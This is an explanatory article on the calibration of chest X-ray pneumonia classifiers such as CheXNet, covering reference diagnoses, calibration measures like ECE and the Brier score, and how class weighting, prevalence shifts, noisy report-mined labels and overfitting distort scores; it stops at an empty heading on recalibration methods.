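# Calibration of pneumonia detection models on chest X-rays and their reliability in clinical and web-based use

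## What a pneumonia score is and how calibration is measured

A pneumonia detection model is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for images that look more like pneumonia. Hospital software and websites often display the number as a percentage, and most people will read "30%" as a 30% chance of disease. This reading is justified if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all the patients to whom it gives 30% have pneumonia, and likewise for every other value. Until someone has checked this on patients with a known diagnosis, the number is only a score for ranking images and may not reflect the actual chance of disease.

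The check requires a decision about who counts as having pneumonia, which is less simple than it sounds.

### Diagnosing pneumonia

Pneumonia is a lower respiratory tract infection that inflames the alveoli, the small air sacs of the lung. Signs and symptoms such as fever and cough do not distinguish it from other chest infections. The American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), therefore requires both clinical signs and symptoms and an image that confirms the inflammation. It does not require laboratory tests to identify the microbe, because they miss too many cases.

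In most places the image is a chest X-ray. It shows a pale patch where fluid or inflamed tissue has replaced air, but fluid from heart failure, a collapsed piece of lung or a tumour can leave a similar patch, and an early or small pneumonia may leave none. The guideline panel pooled 11 studies, with 939 patients, that checked X-rays against computed tomography (CT), a more detailed scan. Sensitivity, the share of people with pneumonia whose X-ray showed it, had a median of 70% and ranged from 16% to 94% across studies. Specificity, the share of people without pneumonia whose X-ray showed no sign of it, had a median of 55% and ranged from 0% to 94%. All these patients had CT for clinical reasons, sometimes because pneumonia was strongly suspected despite a clear X-ray, so the figures do not apply to everyone who arrives with a cough. Lung ultrasound did better in the same patients, and the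 panel accepts it as an alternative where clinicians have the skill.

*Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter reference standard. An expert panel diagnosed 430 patients with suspected pneumonia in Geneva and Paris, using their scans, laboratory results and the later course of their illness. Senior radiologists who read only the X-ray agreed with the panel in 71% to 76% of patients and missed about three in ten of the confirmed pneumonias. Emergency physicians agreed in 63% to 64%. Radiologists who read CT scans agreed in 79% of patients in the Geneva group, whose median age was 84, and 90% in Paris. The panel had seen the same CT scans, which inflates these last two figures.

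Readers also disagree with one another. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (2014) compared the first radiology report on 169 children's X-rays in northern England with a second reading by a specialist chest radiologist. The two differed in 22% of cases, and kappa was 0.70. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* (2018) found a kappa of 0.68 on confirmed pneumonia between two readers in Kenya who applied those standards. Agreement drops when the readers differ in training. *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* (2024) found a kappa of 0.505 between radiologists and emergency paediatricians over 1,373 X-rays, and only 0.440 on those that doctors had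 ordered because of fever or respiratory symptoms. In *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children* (2007), three paediatric residents who read X-rays of 200 wheezing children reached only 0.2. That last figure reflects inexperienced readers and difficult patients more than it does radiologists, but even at the highest of these kappas, two competent readers can label the same X-ray differently.

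### CheXNet and its test

The best-known pneumonia classifier is *CheXNet*, from Stanford University. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built it from a 121-layer DenseNet, a neural network design with many direct connections between layers. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They replaced its last layer with a single output and applied a sigmoid function, which converts that output to a score between 0 and 1. They then trained the network on chest X-rays, with a loss function weighted to make up for the rarity of pneumonia.

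The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public dataset that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health's hospital. The names differ because the first release covered eight findings and the enlarged one covered fourteen. ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its labels are report-mined, meaning that software extracted them from the radiologists' written reports. Wang and colleagues counted only 1,353 images (1.2%) with the label "pneumonia".

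Rajpurkar and colleagues set aside 420 images for testing and asked four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, to label them. The radiologists saw one frontal view and no patient history. The lack of history was a handicap because, as the paper explains, the same shadow may be properly called "pneumonia" in a patient with fever and cough, but only something vaguer, such as "infiltration", in a patient without them.

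The yardstick was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of flagged images that truly show the disease, and recall is the share of diseased images that the reader flags (another name for sensitivity). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Since there was no independent diagnosis for the 420 images, each radiologist's labels and CheXNet's labels served in turn as the reference. CheXNet's F1 is the average of its scores against the four radiologists, and each radiologist's F1 is the average of their scores against the other three and CheXNet. CheXNet scored 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481), and the radiologists averaged 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The difference was statistically significant, but one of the four radiologists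 scored higher than the model, at 0.442.

All of these scores are low. If two readers each flag 100 images, an F1 of 0.39 means that they flagged 39 of the same images. F1 is the same whichever of the two readers is treated as the reference, so the average F1 between radiologists can be calculated from the published figures, and it is about 0.37. The test therefore showed that CheXNet agreed with radiologists slightly more than radiologists agreed with each other. The 420 images provide no evidence about whether any of them was right about the patients.

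Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained a version for all fourteen findings and reported its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks images. Pneumonia had an AUROC of 0.768, the second lowest of the fourteen. F1 depends only on which images land above the operating threshold, the score at which the software reports pneumonia (the paper does not state this threshold). AUROC depends only on the order of the images. Neither measures how accurate the score values are, yet the paper describes the output as "the probability of pneumonia" and reports no calibration measure. This omission was not unusual. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite systematic reviews of medical prediction models, which found that calibration was checked far less often than ranking.

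Chest X-ray models have changed a great deal since 2017. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2026) compares several foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Some of them can classify an image given only a list of disease names. For writing whole reports, *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) calls vision-language models, which handle images and text together, the "dominant paradigm". ChestX-ray14 is still a common test dataset, used for instance in *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026). Miscalibration also remains a problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested models built on the vision-language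 system MedCLIP for a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, and found them miscalibrated to some degree in every setting it tried.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write S for the score that a model gives a patient, and Y for the patient's true state, 1 with pneumonia and 0 without. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, state the condition for a two-way classifier in one line:

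P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if, among patients with score s, the proportion with the disease is s. This condition applies to groups, so a model can meet it even if the patients who score 0.30 are a mixture of people whose real risk, given everything a doctor could know, is 10% and people whose real risk is 50%. Van Calster and colleagues reserve the term "strong calibration" for a model whose scores match the real risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian.

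The condition also depends on what Y stands for, so a claim of calibration is incomplete without a stated reference diagnosis. Hofmeister and colleagues trained their own network on report-based labels, and its AUROC was 0.985 on held-out images with the same kind of label but about 0.74 against the expert panel. Some of that drop may come from the change in hospitals and patients.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the model ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. It is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

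A model's calibration can change while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose a programmer squares every score from a perfectly calibrated model before displaying it. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but 30% of the patients who now score 0.09 have pneumonia. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a more extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but puts even a woman at extreme risk below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

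Two models used in Britain to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a validation on two million patients. NICE Framingham had the slightly higher AUROC but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2 (Van Calster et al., 2019).

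### Putting a number on miscalibration

Few patients share exactly the same score, so researchers cannot check the condition above at every value of s. The standard method is to sort patients into bins of similar scores and compare the mean score in each bin with the observed frequency of disease. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with mean score on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low.

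The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the patients:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in bin k, N is the total number of patients, oₖ is the fraction of patients in the bin who have pneumonia, and pₖ is their mean score. The following example uses 100 invented patients, 23 of whom have pneumonia. To simplify the arithmetic, everyone in a bin has the same score.

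| Score | Patients | With pneumonia | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095, so the scores differ from the observed pneumonia rates by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The model ranks these patients moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.75.

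ECE drops the direction of the errors, and here the direction is informative. The score is too low for the patients at the bottom and too high for those at the top. Two older measures from medical statistics pick this up. Both begin with the logit of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. An analyst fits a logistic regression of the true outcomes on the logit:

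logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(s)

The fitted b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. The predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1, as with these patients, for whom it is about 0.5, and not extreme enough if it is above 1. To find the calibration intercept, the analyst holds b at 1 and fits only a. The intercept is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the scores are too high on average. In the example it is about −0.36, because the scores add up to 26.5 expected cases and there were 23. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which researchers in Innsbruck tested a model for blocked coronary arteries developed elsewhere and found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal, since the curve can bend in the middle without changing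 either value much.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the Brier score, a patient with pneumonia and a pneumonia score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a patient without pneumonia and the same score adds 0.81. Lower values are better, and they reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that the true probabilities get a better value on average than any other set of predictions. F1 lacks this property, and of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed in 2024, it was the only one to fail both of their tests, properness and a clear purpose.

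The Brier score depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. A model that assigns every patient a probability equal to the prevalence π scores π × (1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients are ill and 0.09 when a tenth are. For the pneumonia label in ChestX-ray14 it is 0.012, so a model can get a seemingly excellent score on that dataset without using the images. A scaled version corrects for this by dividing the model's Brier score by that of the prevalence-only model and subtracting the result from 1.

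### What ECE leaves out

The prevalence-only model also shows the main weakness of ECE. If each of the 100 invented patients gets a score of 0.23, they all fall into one bin, whose mean score and observed frequency are both 0.23, so the ECE is exactly zero. This is better than the ECE of the model in the table, but the prevalence-only model is useless because it cannot distinguish between patients (its AUROC is 0.5). The Brier score (lower is better) ranks the two correctly, with 0.161 for the model in the table and 0.177 for the prevalence-only model. Without a measure of discrimination, a low ECE is therefore not evidence that a model is useful.

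Because ECE weights each bin by its size, it can hide large errors when a disease is rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients receive a score of 0.01, and about 1% of them have pneumonia. The other ten, the only patients the software would flag, receive 0.90, and three of them have pneumonia. The score is 60 percentage points too high for those ten, but the ECE is only about 0.006. *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework* (Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza, 2023) makes the general criticism that ECE does not measure calibration in separate regions of the scale or distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

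The ECE also depends on how patients are grouped into bins. If the same 100 patients from the table are put into a single bin, the mean score is 0.265 and the observed rate is 0.23. The ECE falls from 0.095 to 0.035 because scores that are too low cancel some of those that are too high. Kängsepp and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed rule for choosing bins and that most use 10, 15 or 20, some of equal width on the scale and some with equal numbers of patients. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that, for a classifier of everyday photographs, the customary 15 bins gave a calibration error of around 0.02 when the true error was at least twice as large.

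Narrower bins do not solve the problem, because small groups are noisy and ECE counts every chance deviation as an error. In a group of ten patients who each have a true risk of 30%, the observed frequency will differ from 0.30 by 0.11 on average, even if the model correctly predicts 30% for each patient. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that, for this reason, the bias of binned ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In its simulations, bins with equal numbers of cases gave estimates closer to the true error than bins of equal width. Two ECEs are comparable only when they come from the same binning and similar numbers of patients, and small differences between published values deserve little weight.

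For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues treat the reliability diagram, with confidence intervals, as the main tool and any single number as secondary. Their 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise diagram. At the frequency of the pneumonia label in ChestX-ray14, a test set would need more than 16,000 images to include 200 positive ones.

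### Two quantities with one name

Papers use "ECE" for two quantities. The formula above compares the predicted probability of disease with the frequency of disease. Much of the machine learning literature instead compares confidence with accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to whichever answer it scores higher, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If an X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.10, the higher-scoring answer is "no pneumonia" and the confidence is 0.90.

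Whether the ECE is computed on the probability of disease or on confidence can decide whether a model passes. Suppose 50 patients have a score of 0.10 and none of them is ill, and another 50 have a score of 0.90 and 40 of them are ill. The model overstates the risk in both groups by ten percentage points, so the ECE on the probability of disease is 0.10. But the model's confidence is 0.90 for all 100 patients, because a score of 0.10 means it is 90% confident that the patient is healthy. Its answer is correct for 90 of them, 50 in the low group and 40 in the high group, so the ECE on confidence is zero. A doctor who wants to know a patient's risk of pneumonia needs the ECE on the probability of disease, because the ECE on confidence can hide errors in that risk.

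Famiglini and colleagues describe the two formulas as in conflict, since one is based on the frequency of outcomes and the other on accuracy. Papers have mixed the two since at least 2019, when *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* defined calibration through the true probability of a class but wrote ECE with accuracy and confidence. Chest X-ray research still mixes them. Within two sentences, *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) explains calibration as agreement with "empirical correctness" and ECE as agreement with "true outcome frequencies". *GazeRIB* (2026) keeps them separate by analysing confidence for its four grades of severity and calculating a separate binary ECE for abnormal against normal images. If a paper does not specify which formula it uses, the reliability diagram often makes this clear. With only two possible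 answers, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so a diagram whose points all lie in the right-hand half probably plots confidence.

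## Why a CheXNet-style score is not the probability of pneumonia

A reliability diagram can show that a model's scores are too high or too low, but not why. The way Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet explains much of its error, and a little algebra gives the size of the error that their method should produce.

### The weighted training loss

Training adjusts a network's internal settings step by step to reduce a number called the loss. For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss is cross-entropy. An image with the pneumonia label and score a adds −ln(a) to the loss. This amount is close to zero when a is near 1 and grows without limit as a falls towards 0. An image without the label adds −ln(1 − a).

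Only about 1.2% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the pneumonia label, so the other images dominate an ordinary loss. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the two groups the same total weight by multiplying the loss of each positive image by the share of negatives in the training set, about 0.99, and the loss of each negative image by the share of positives, about 0.01. With this weighting, the model's score no longer estimates the probability of pneumonia.

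Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived the change. Take all the images to which the network gives the same score a, and let p be the share of them with the pneumonia label. If b is the weight on positives and 1 − b the weight on negatives, the average loss for these images is

−b × p × ln(a) − (1 − b) × (1 − p) × ln(1 − a)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to a is zero, which happens when

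b × p / a = (1 − b) × (1 − p) / (1 − a)

Solving for a gives the score that training rewards:

a = b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p))

If b is 0.5, this reduces to a = p, and the score is calibrated. If b is larger, the best score is higher than the true frequency. Solving the same equation for p turns the score back into a probability:

p = (1 − b) × a / (b + (1 − 2b) × a)

With a weight of b = 0.99, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, a score of 0.9 to about 8%, and a score of 0.99 to 50%. The unrounded weight, 0.988, gives 1.2%, 10% and 55%. A network that had learned nothing about pneumonia would minimise this loss by giving every image a score of about 0.5. A user would read that score as an even chance of disease.

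The weights multiply the predicted odds of pneumonia (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is not) by b / (1 − b), which is 99 here. On the logit scale, this adds about 4.6 to every prediction, so a model with no other fault would have a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of about −4.6. Adding a constant leaves the images in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. F1 also stays the same if the developer moves the operating threshold to match.

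Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on CheXNet's own task. They trained the same kind of network on ChestX-ray14 with positive weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. For each weight, they gave every image the average score of 80 networks that had not seen it in training, then drew a reliability diagram with the images in ten equal-sized groups. Only the scores from the 0.5 weight lay on the diagonal. The scores from the other two weights were too high, by far the most at 0.99, and both sets followed the curves that the formula predicts. Applying the inverse formula brought the scores close to the diagonal.

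This is good evidence for the formula at low risks but weak evidence at high ones. Each group holds about 11,200 images, and only 1,353 images in the whole dataset have the pneumonia label, so even if all of them fell into the top group, the frequency there would be 12%. The claim that 0.99 means 50% is therefore still supported only by the algebra. Caplin and colleagues also think the fit was probably so close because they averaged many networks, since single deep networks are also overconfident, which the formula does not correct. A hospital with one trained copy of CheXNet should expect a less close fit.

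Developers who balance the training data, instead of weighting the loss, run into the same problem. They may repeat positive images, discard negative ones or create artificial positives with a method called SMOTE. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) discarded negatives when they trained models on four large X-ray collections. Caplin and colleagues show that for every class weight, some amount of resampling distorts the scores in the same way.

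Similar evidence comes from other medical prediction models. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study of logistic regression in which all three methods of balancing the data strongly overestimated risks and did not improve AUROC. Balancing improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, but moving the threshold improved it just as much. A later study of 1,566 models on four health databases also found overestimated risks and generally no gain in AUROC. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's own sample reported a calibration measure. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) lists class weighting among the common corrections for class imbalance and warns that shifting the class balance may distort predicted probabilities.

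Weighting might help a network learn the features of a rare disease, but Caplin and colleagues treat it as an open question whether weights change what a network learns or only how that learning is converted into scores. If weights change only the conversion, the inverse formula can fully undo their effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations from 2025 in which recalibration could not always undo the damage from balancing the data, which suggests that the formula will sometimes not be enough.

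None of this applies to the version of CheXNet that covers fourteen findings, because Rajpurkar and colleagues trained it on the unweighted sum of fourteen ordinary cross-entropy losses, so b is in effect 0.5. The two models share a name and almost all of their design, but if both had been trained perfectly, a pneumonia score of 0.5 would mean a probability of about 1% from the pneumonia-only model and 50% from the fourteen-finding model. Users can't interpret a "CheXNet score" displayed by software until the supplier says which loss the model was trained with.

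### A change in prevalence

Suppose that a developer has removed the effect of the weights, and the model is now calibrated at the hospital that supplied its training images. It will usually be wrong again at a hospital where pneumonia is more or less common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why. If π is the prevalence, then

odds of pneumonia given the image = [P(image | pneumonia) / P(image | no pneumonia)] × [π / (1 − π)]

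The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such an image occurs in patients with and without the disease. The second is the odds of pneumonia before anyone has looked at the image. If the likelihood ratio stays the same while prevalence changes from π₁ to π₂, only the second bracket changes:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Prevalence can differ greatly between institutions. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three institutions. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at one and 34.2% at another. Moving from the lower prevalence to the higher one multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 43, so a prediction of 10% (odds of 0.11) becomes 83% (odds of about 4.75).

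The probability that a patient with a given X-ray finding has pneumonia depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients being tested. For example, a shadow might appear on the X-rays of 46% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of patients without it. Among 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 1.2%, it would appear in 55 of the 120 with pneumonia and 494 of the 9,880 without, so 10% of patients with the shadow would have pneumonia. At a prevalence of 34.2%, it would appear in 1,573 of the 3,420 with pneumonia and 329 of the 6,580 without, so 83% of patients with the shadow would have pneumonia.

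The table applies the rule to three predictions from a model that is calibrated at 1.2%. The 4% and 10% settings are invented.

| Prediction at 1.2% prevalence | Correct value at 4% | At 10% | At 34.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 77% | 90% | 98% |

The error is just as large in the other direction. If a model is calibrated at the hospital with a pneumonia prevalence of 34.2% and then used at the one with 1.2%, its prediction of 50% should be about 2%.

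CheXNet's class weights are a special case of this rule. Giving the two groups equal total weight has the same effect on the score as training at a prevalence of 50%, so the raw score would be roughly right in a clinic where half of all patients had pneumonia. A raw score of 0.9 would mean a 90% probability of pneumonia in that clinic, 82% at a prevalence of 34.2% and 10% at 1.2%. Caplin and colleagues note that formulas for this adjustment date back to Elkan (2001) and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002).

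A hospital needs to know its own prevalence to use the rule, and even a moderate error in that figure changes the result. If the true prevalence at the second hospital were 20% rather than 34.2%, the rule would convert the 10% prediction to 70% instead of 83%.

The rule also assumes that X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same at both hospitals, as do X-rays of patients without it. This is most plausible within one hospital, for example when a winter wave of infections raises the number of cases but the scanners and the type of patient stay the same. It is much less plausible between hospitals, because whatever makes pneumonia more common in one place often changes the images too. An intensive care unit has more pneumonia than an outpatient clinic, and its cases are also more severe. Its other patients are more likely to have fluid on the lungs or a collapsed lobe, either of which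 can resemble pneumonia, and many have tubes and drains in view.

Differences between sites are easy to detect in the images. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray from four public collections, three American and one Spanish, using only the pixels. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The network had an average sensitivity of 98.5% and specificity of 99.6%, which they attribute to differences in scanners, image processing and text printed on the films. Such differences can cause errors if a pneumonia model relies on them. For example, a model trained where portable scanners were used mainly for very ill patients may raise its score for any image from a portable scanner. The likelihood ratio it learned will then be wrong elsewhere, and changing π cannot correct it.

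### What the label means

Even at its own hospital, a perfectly calibrated model gives the probability of its label, which can differ from the probability of disease. In ChestX-ray14, software assigned the labels by searching radiologists' reports, so a calibrated prediction of 80% means an 80% chance that the software would mark the patient's report as positive for pneumonia. This equals the chance of disease only if the software classifies the report correctly, the report describes the image fully, and the image shows the disease, and each of these conditions often fails.

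Labelling software often makes errors because radiologists frequently mention pneumonia to rule it out. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", yet the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. (Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air.) They asked two radiologists to review 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each of two large collections. The two radiologists agreed with the label for 45% and 40% of the images from MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and for 35% and 15% of those from CheXpert, from Stanford. These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 20 images. Across all six findings in the CheXpert sample, at least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist's reading for 64 of these. Most of the errors therefore arose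 when software converted the report's text into a label.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, reviewed 50 images labeled as pneumonia in ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet. He judged the label correct for 60% of them when he accepted anything that could plausibly be pneumonia, and for 50% when he used a standard closer to ordinary practice. He did not look for pneumonia in images without the pneumonia label, so his figures can't be used to estimate how many cases the labeling software missed.

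Oakden-Rayner argues that better text-mining software would not solve the problem, because reports are not complete descriptions of images. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about. The choice of categories also causes problems. ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, and CheXNet's training treated every image without the pneumonia label as a negative, even if a radiologist had described the same kind of shadow as an infiltration. *CheXpert* (2019) acknowledges that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis and explains that its pneumonia label marks images suggesting infection.

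Two studies have compared reports with images directly. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected 650 X-rays and their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports and the reports without seeing the images, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Pneumonia was too rare for the main analysis, so the closest finding is consolidation. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described it (kappa 0.94). Agreement between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22, and 93 of the 148 consolidation-positive reports belonged to images without a positive label.

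A gap this large reflects a difference in information, not carelessness. The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come, and could call a shadow "consolidation" where someone with only the image would say "opacity", a general word for any pale area. Fytas and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label "answer different questions", one about what is visible and the other about what a doctor made of it in context. They also found low agreement within reports. In a second sample of 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, labels from the "findings" section, which describes the image, and the "impression" section, which interprets it, had an average kappa of 0.31 over four findings. What the score predicts therefore depends on which section the developer takes the labels from. The choice between image and report labels can also change which model appears best. For consolidation in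 the Cambridge sample, the model that ranked first against image labels ranked thirteenth against report labels.

Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, found a similar gap between report labels and image labels in 500 studies from Stanford. The average kappa over eight common categories was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they treated uncertain reports. They counted only 11 mismatches for pneumonia, 6 in one direction and 5 in the other, but fewer than 50 of the 500 images were positive for pneumonia, so even a poor label would agree with the images most of the time.

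Finally, a positive X-ray reading does not establish that the patient has pneumonia. CT scans and expert panels show that X-rays also miss many pneumonias, but how often a positive reading is correct is more useful for interpreting a report-based score. This varies with the patients and the reference diagnosis. *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients with acute heart or lung symptoms, in which CT confirmed only 26.9% of the X-ray reports that mentioned pneumonia, consolidation or a similar finding. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* covers people with suspected lung infection but no respiratory symptoms, and compares their X-rays with the diagnosis 28 days later. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* covers acute admissions with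 respiratory symptoms, and compares X-rays with the diagnoses of three doctors who reviewed the cases against set criteria.

| Patients with an X-ray | Reference | Share with the condition | Positive X-ray readings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,423 with acute heart or lung symptoms | Opacity on CT | about 6% | 26.9% |
| 111 without respiratory symptoms | Diagnosis at day 28 | 7% | 40% (4 of 10) |
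| 121 with respiratory symptoms | Review by three doctors | 48% | 74.1% |

*Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* reports a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 93%, which were used to calculate the 6% in the first row. All the patients in that study had both an X-ray and a CT scan, so they are not typical of everyone who has an X-ray. The rows use different reference standards and are not strictly comparable, but their order is consistent with Bayes' rule. When few patients have pneumonia, most positive readings are false alarms, and a model that predicts those readings perfectly will reproduce the false alarms too.

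A simple formula connects a score that is calibrated to the label with the chance of disease. Let v be the share of labelled patients who have pneumonia and m the share of unlabelled patients who have it. If both are the same at every score s, then

P(pneumonia | s) = v × s + m × (1 − s)

Suppose 50% of patients with the pneumonia label have the disease, in line with Oakden-Rayner's stricter count, and 2% of those without the label do, which is an invented figure. A score of 0.90 then means a 45% chance of pneumonia, 0.10 means 7%, and 0.01 means 2.5%, so high scores overstate the risk and very low scores understate it. With 1.2% of images labelled, the true prevalence would be about 2.6%, and roughly three-quarters of the patients with pneumonia would have no label. In practice, the label is probably correct more often at higher scores, because software and radiologists are more often right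 about obvious cases, so the error at high scores may be smaller than in this example. Measuring the actual rates requires an independent diagnosis for a sample of patients, including some without the label.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

A network can be miscalibrated even if it is trained with an unweighted loss and perfect labels and used at the same hospital. The cause is overfitting, in which the network fits its training images more closely than it can fit new ones. Once nearly all the training images are on the correct side of 0.5, training can still reduce the loss by making the scores more extreme. Raising a positive image's score from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts its loss from 0.010 to 0.001. Caplin and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, a network flexible enough to fit every label exactly would give only scores of 0 and 1. An overfitted network gives new images similarly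 extreme scores, but it is wrong about more of them than it was about the training images.

Class weights shift every logit by the same amount, while overfitting tends to stretch the logits away from zero, which lowers the calibration slope. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 0.91, and a score of 0.01 to a probability of 0.09. The formula from Caplin and colleagues only shifts the logits, so it cannot correct this stretching.

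The classic evidence for overconfidence is a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, *On calibration of modern neural networks*. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), it found that the networks of the time, including DenseNets like the one in CheXNet, systematically gave their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified. How strongly this affects CheXNet is unknown, although Rajpurkar and colleagues limited overfitting by keeping the version of the network with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images.

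In 2021 Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the most accurate recent ones were also well calibrated. Many of these were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, whereas older convolutional networks such as DenseNet scan the image with small filters. Hekler and colleagues later tested still newer designs on ImageNet and found that networks such as ConvNeXt were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their scores implied. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which could be the design, the much larger sets of images used for early training, or techniques that discourage extreme scores.

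These patterns did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to four medical datasets, including one of 5,586 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, one old and one new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. A newer design therefore does not guarantee better calibration on X-rays. The comparison does not show how well any of these networks estimates a child's risk of pneumonia, because Hekler and colleagues calculated ECE on confidence and not on the probability of disease.

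## Recalibration methods and their results on X-rays from the same source

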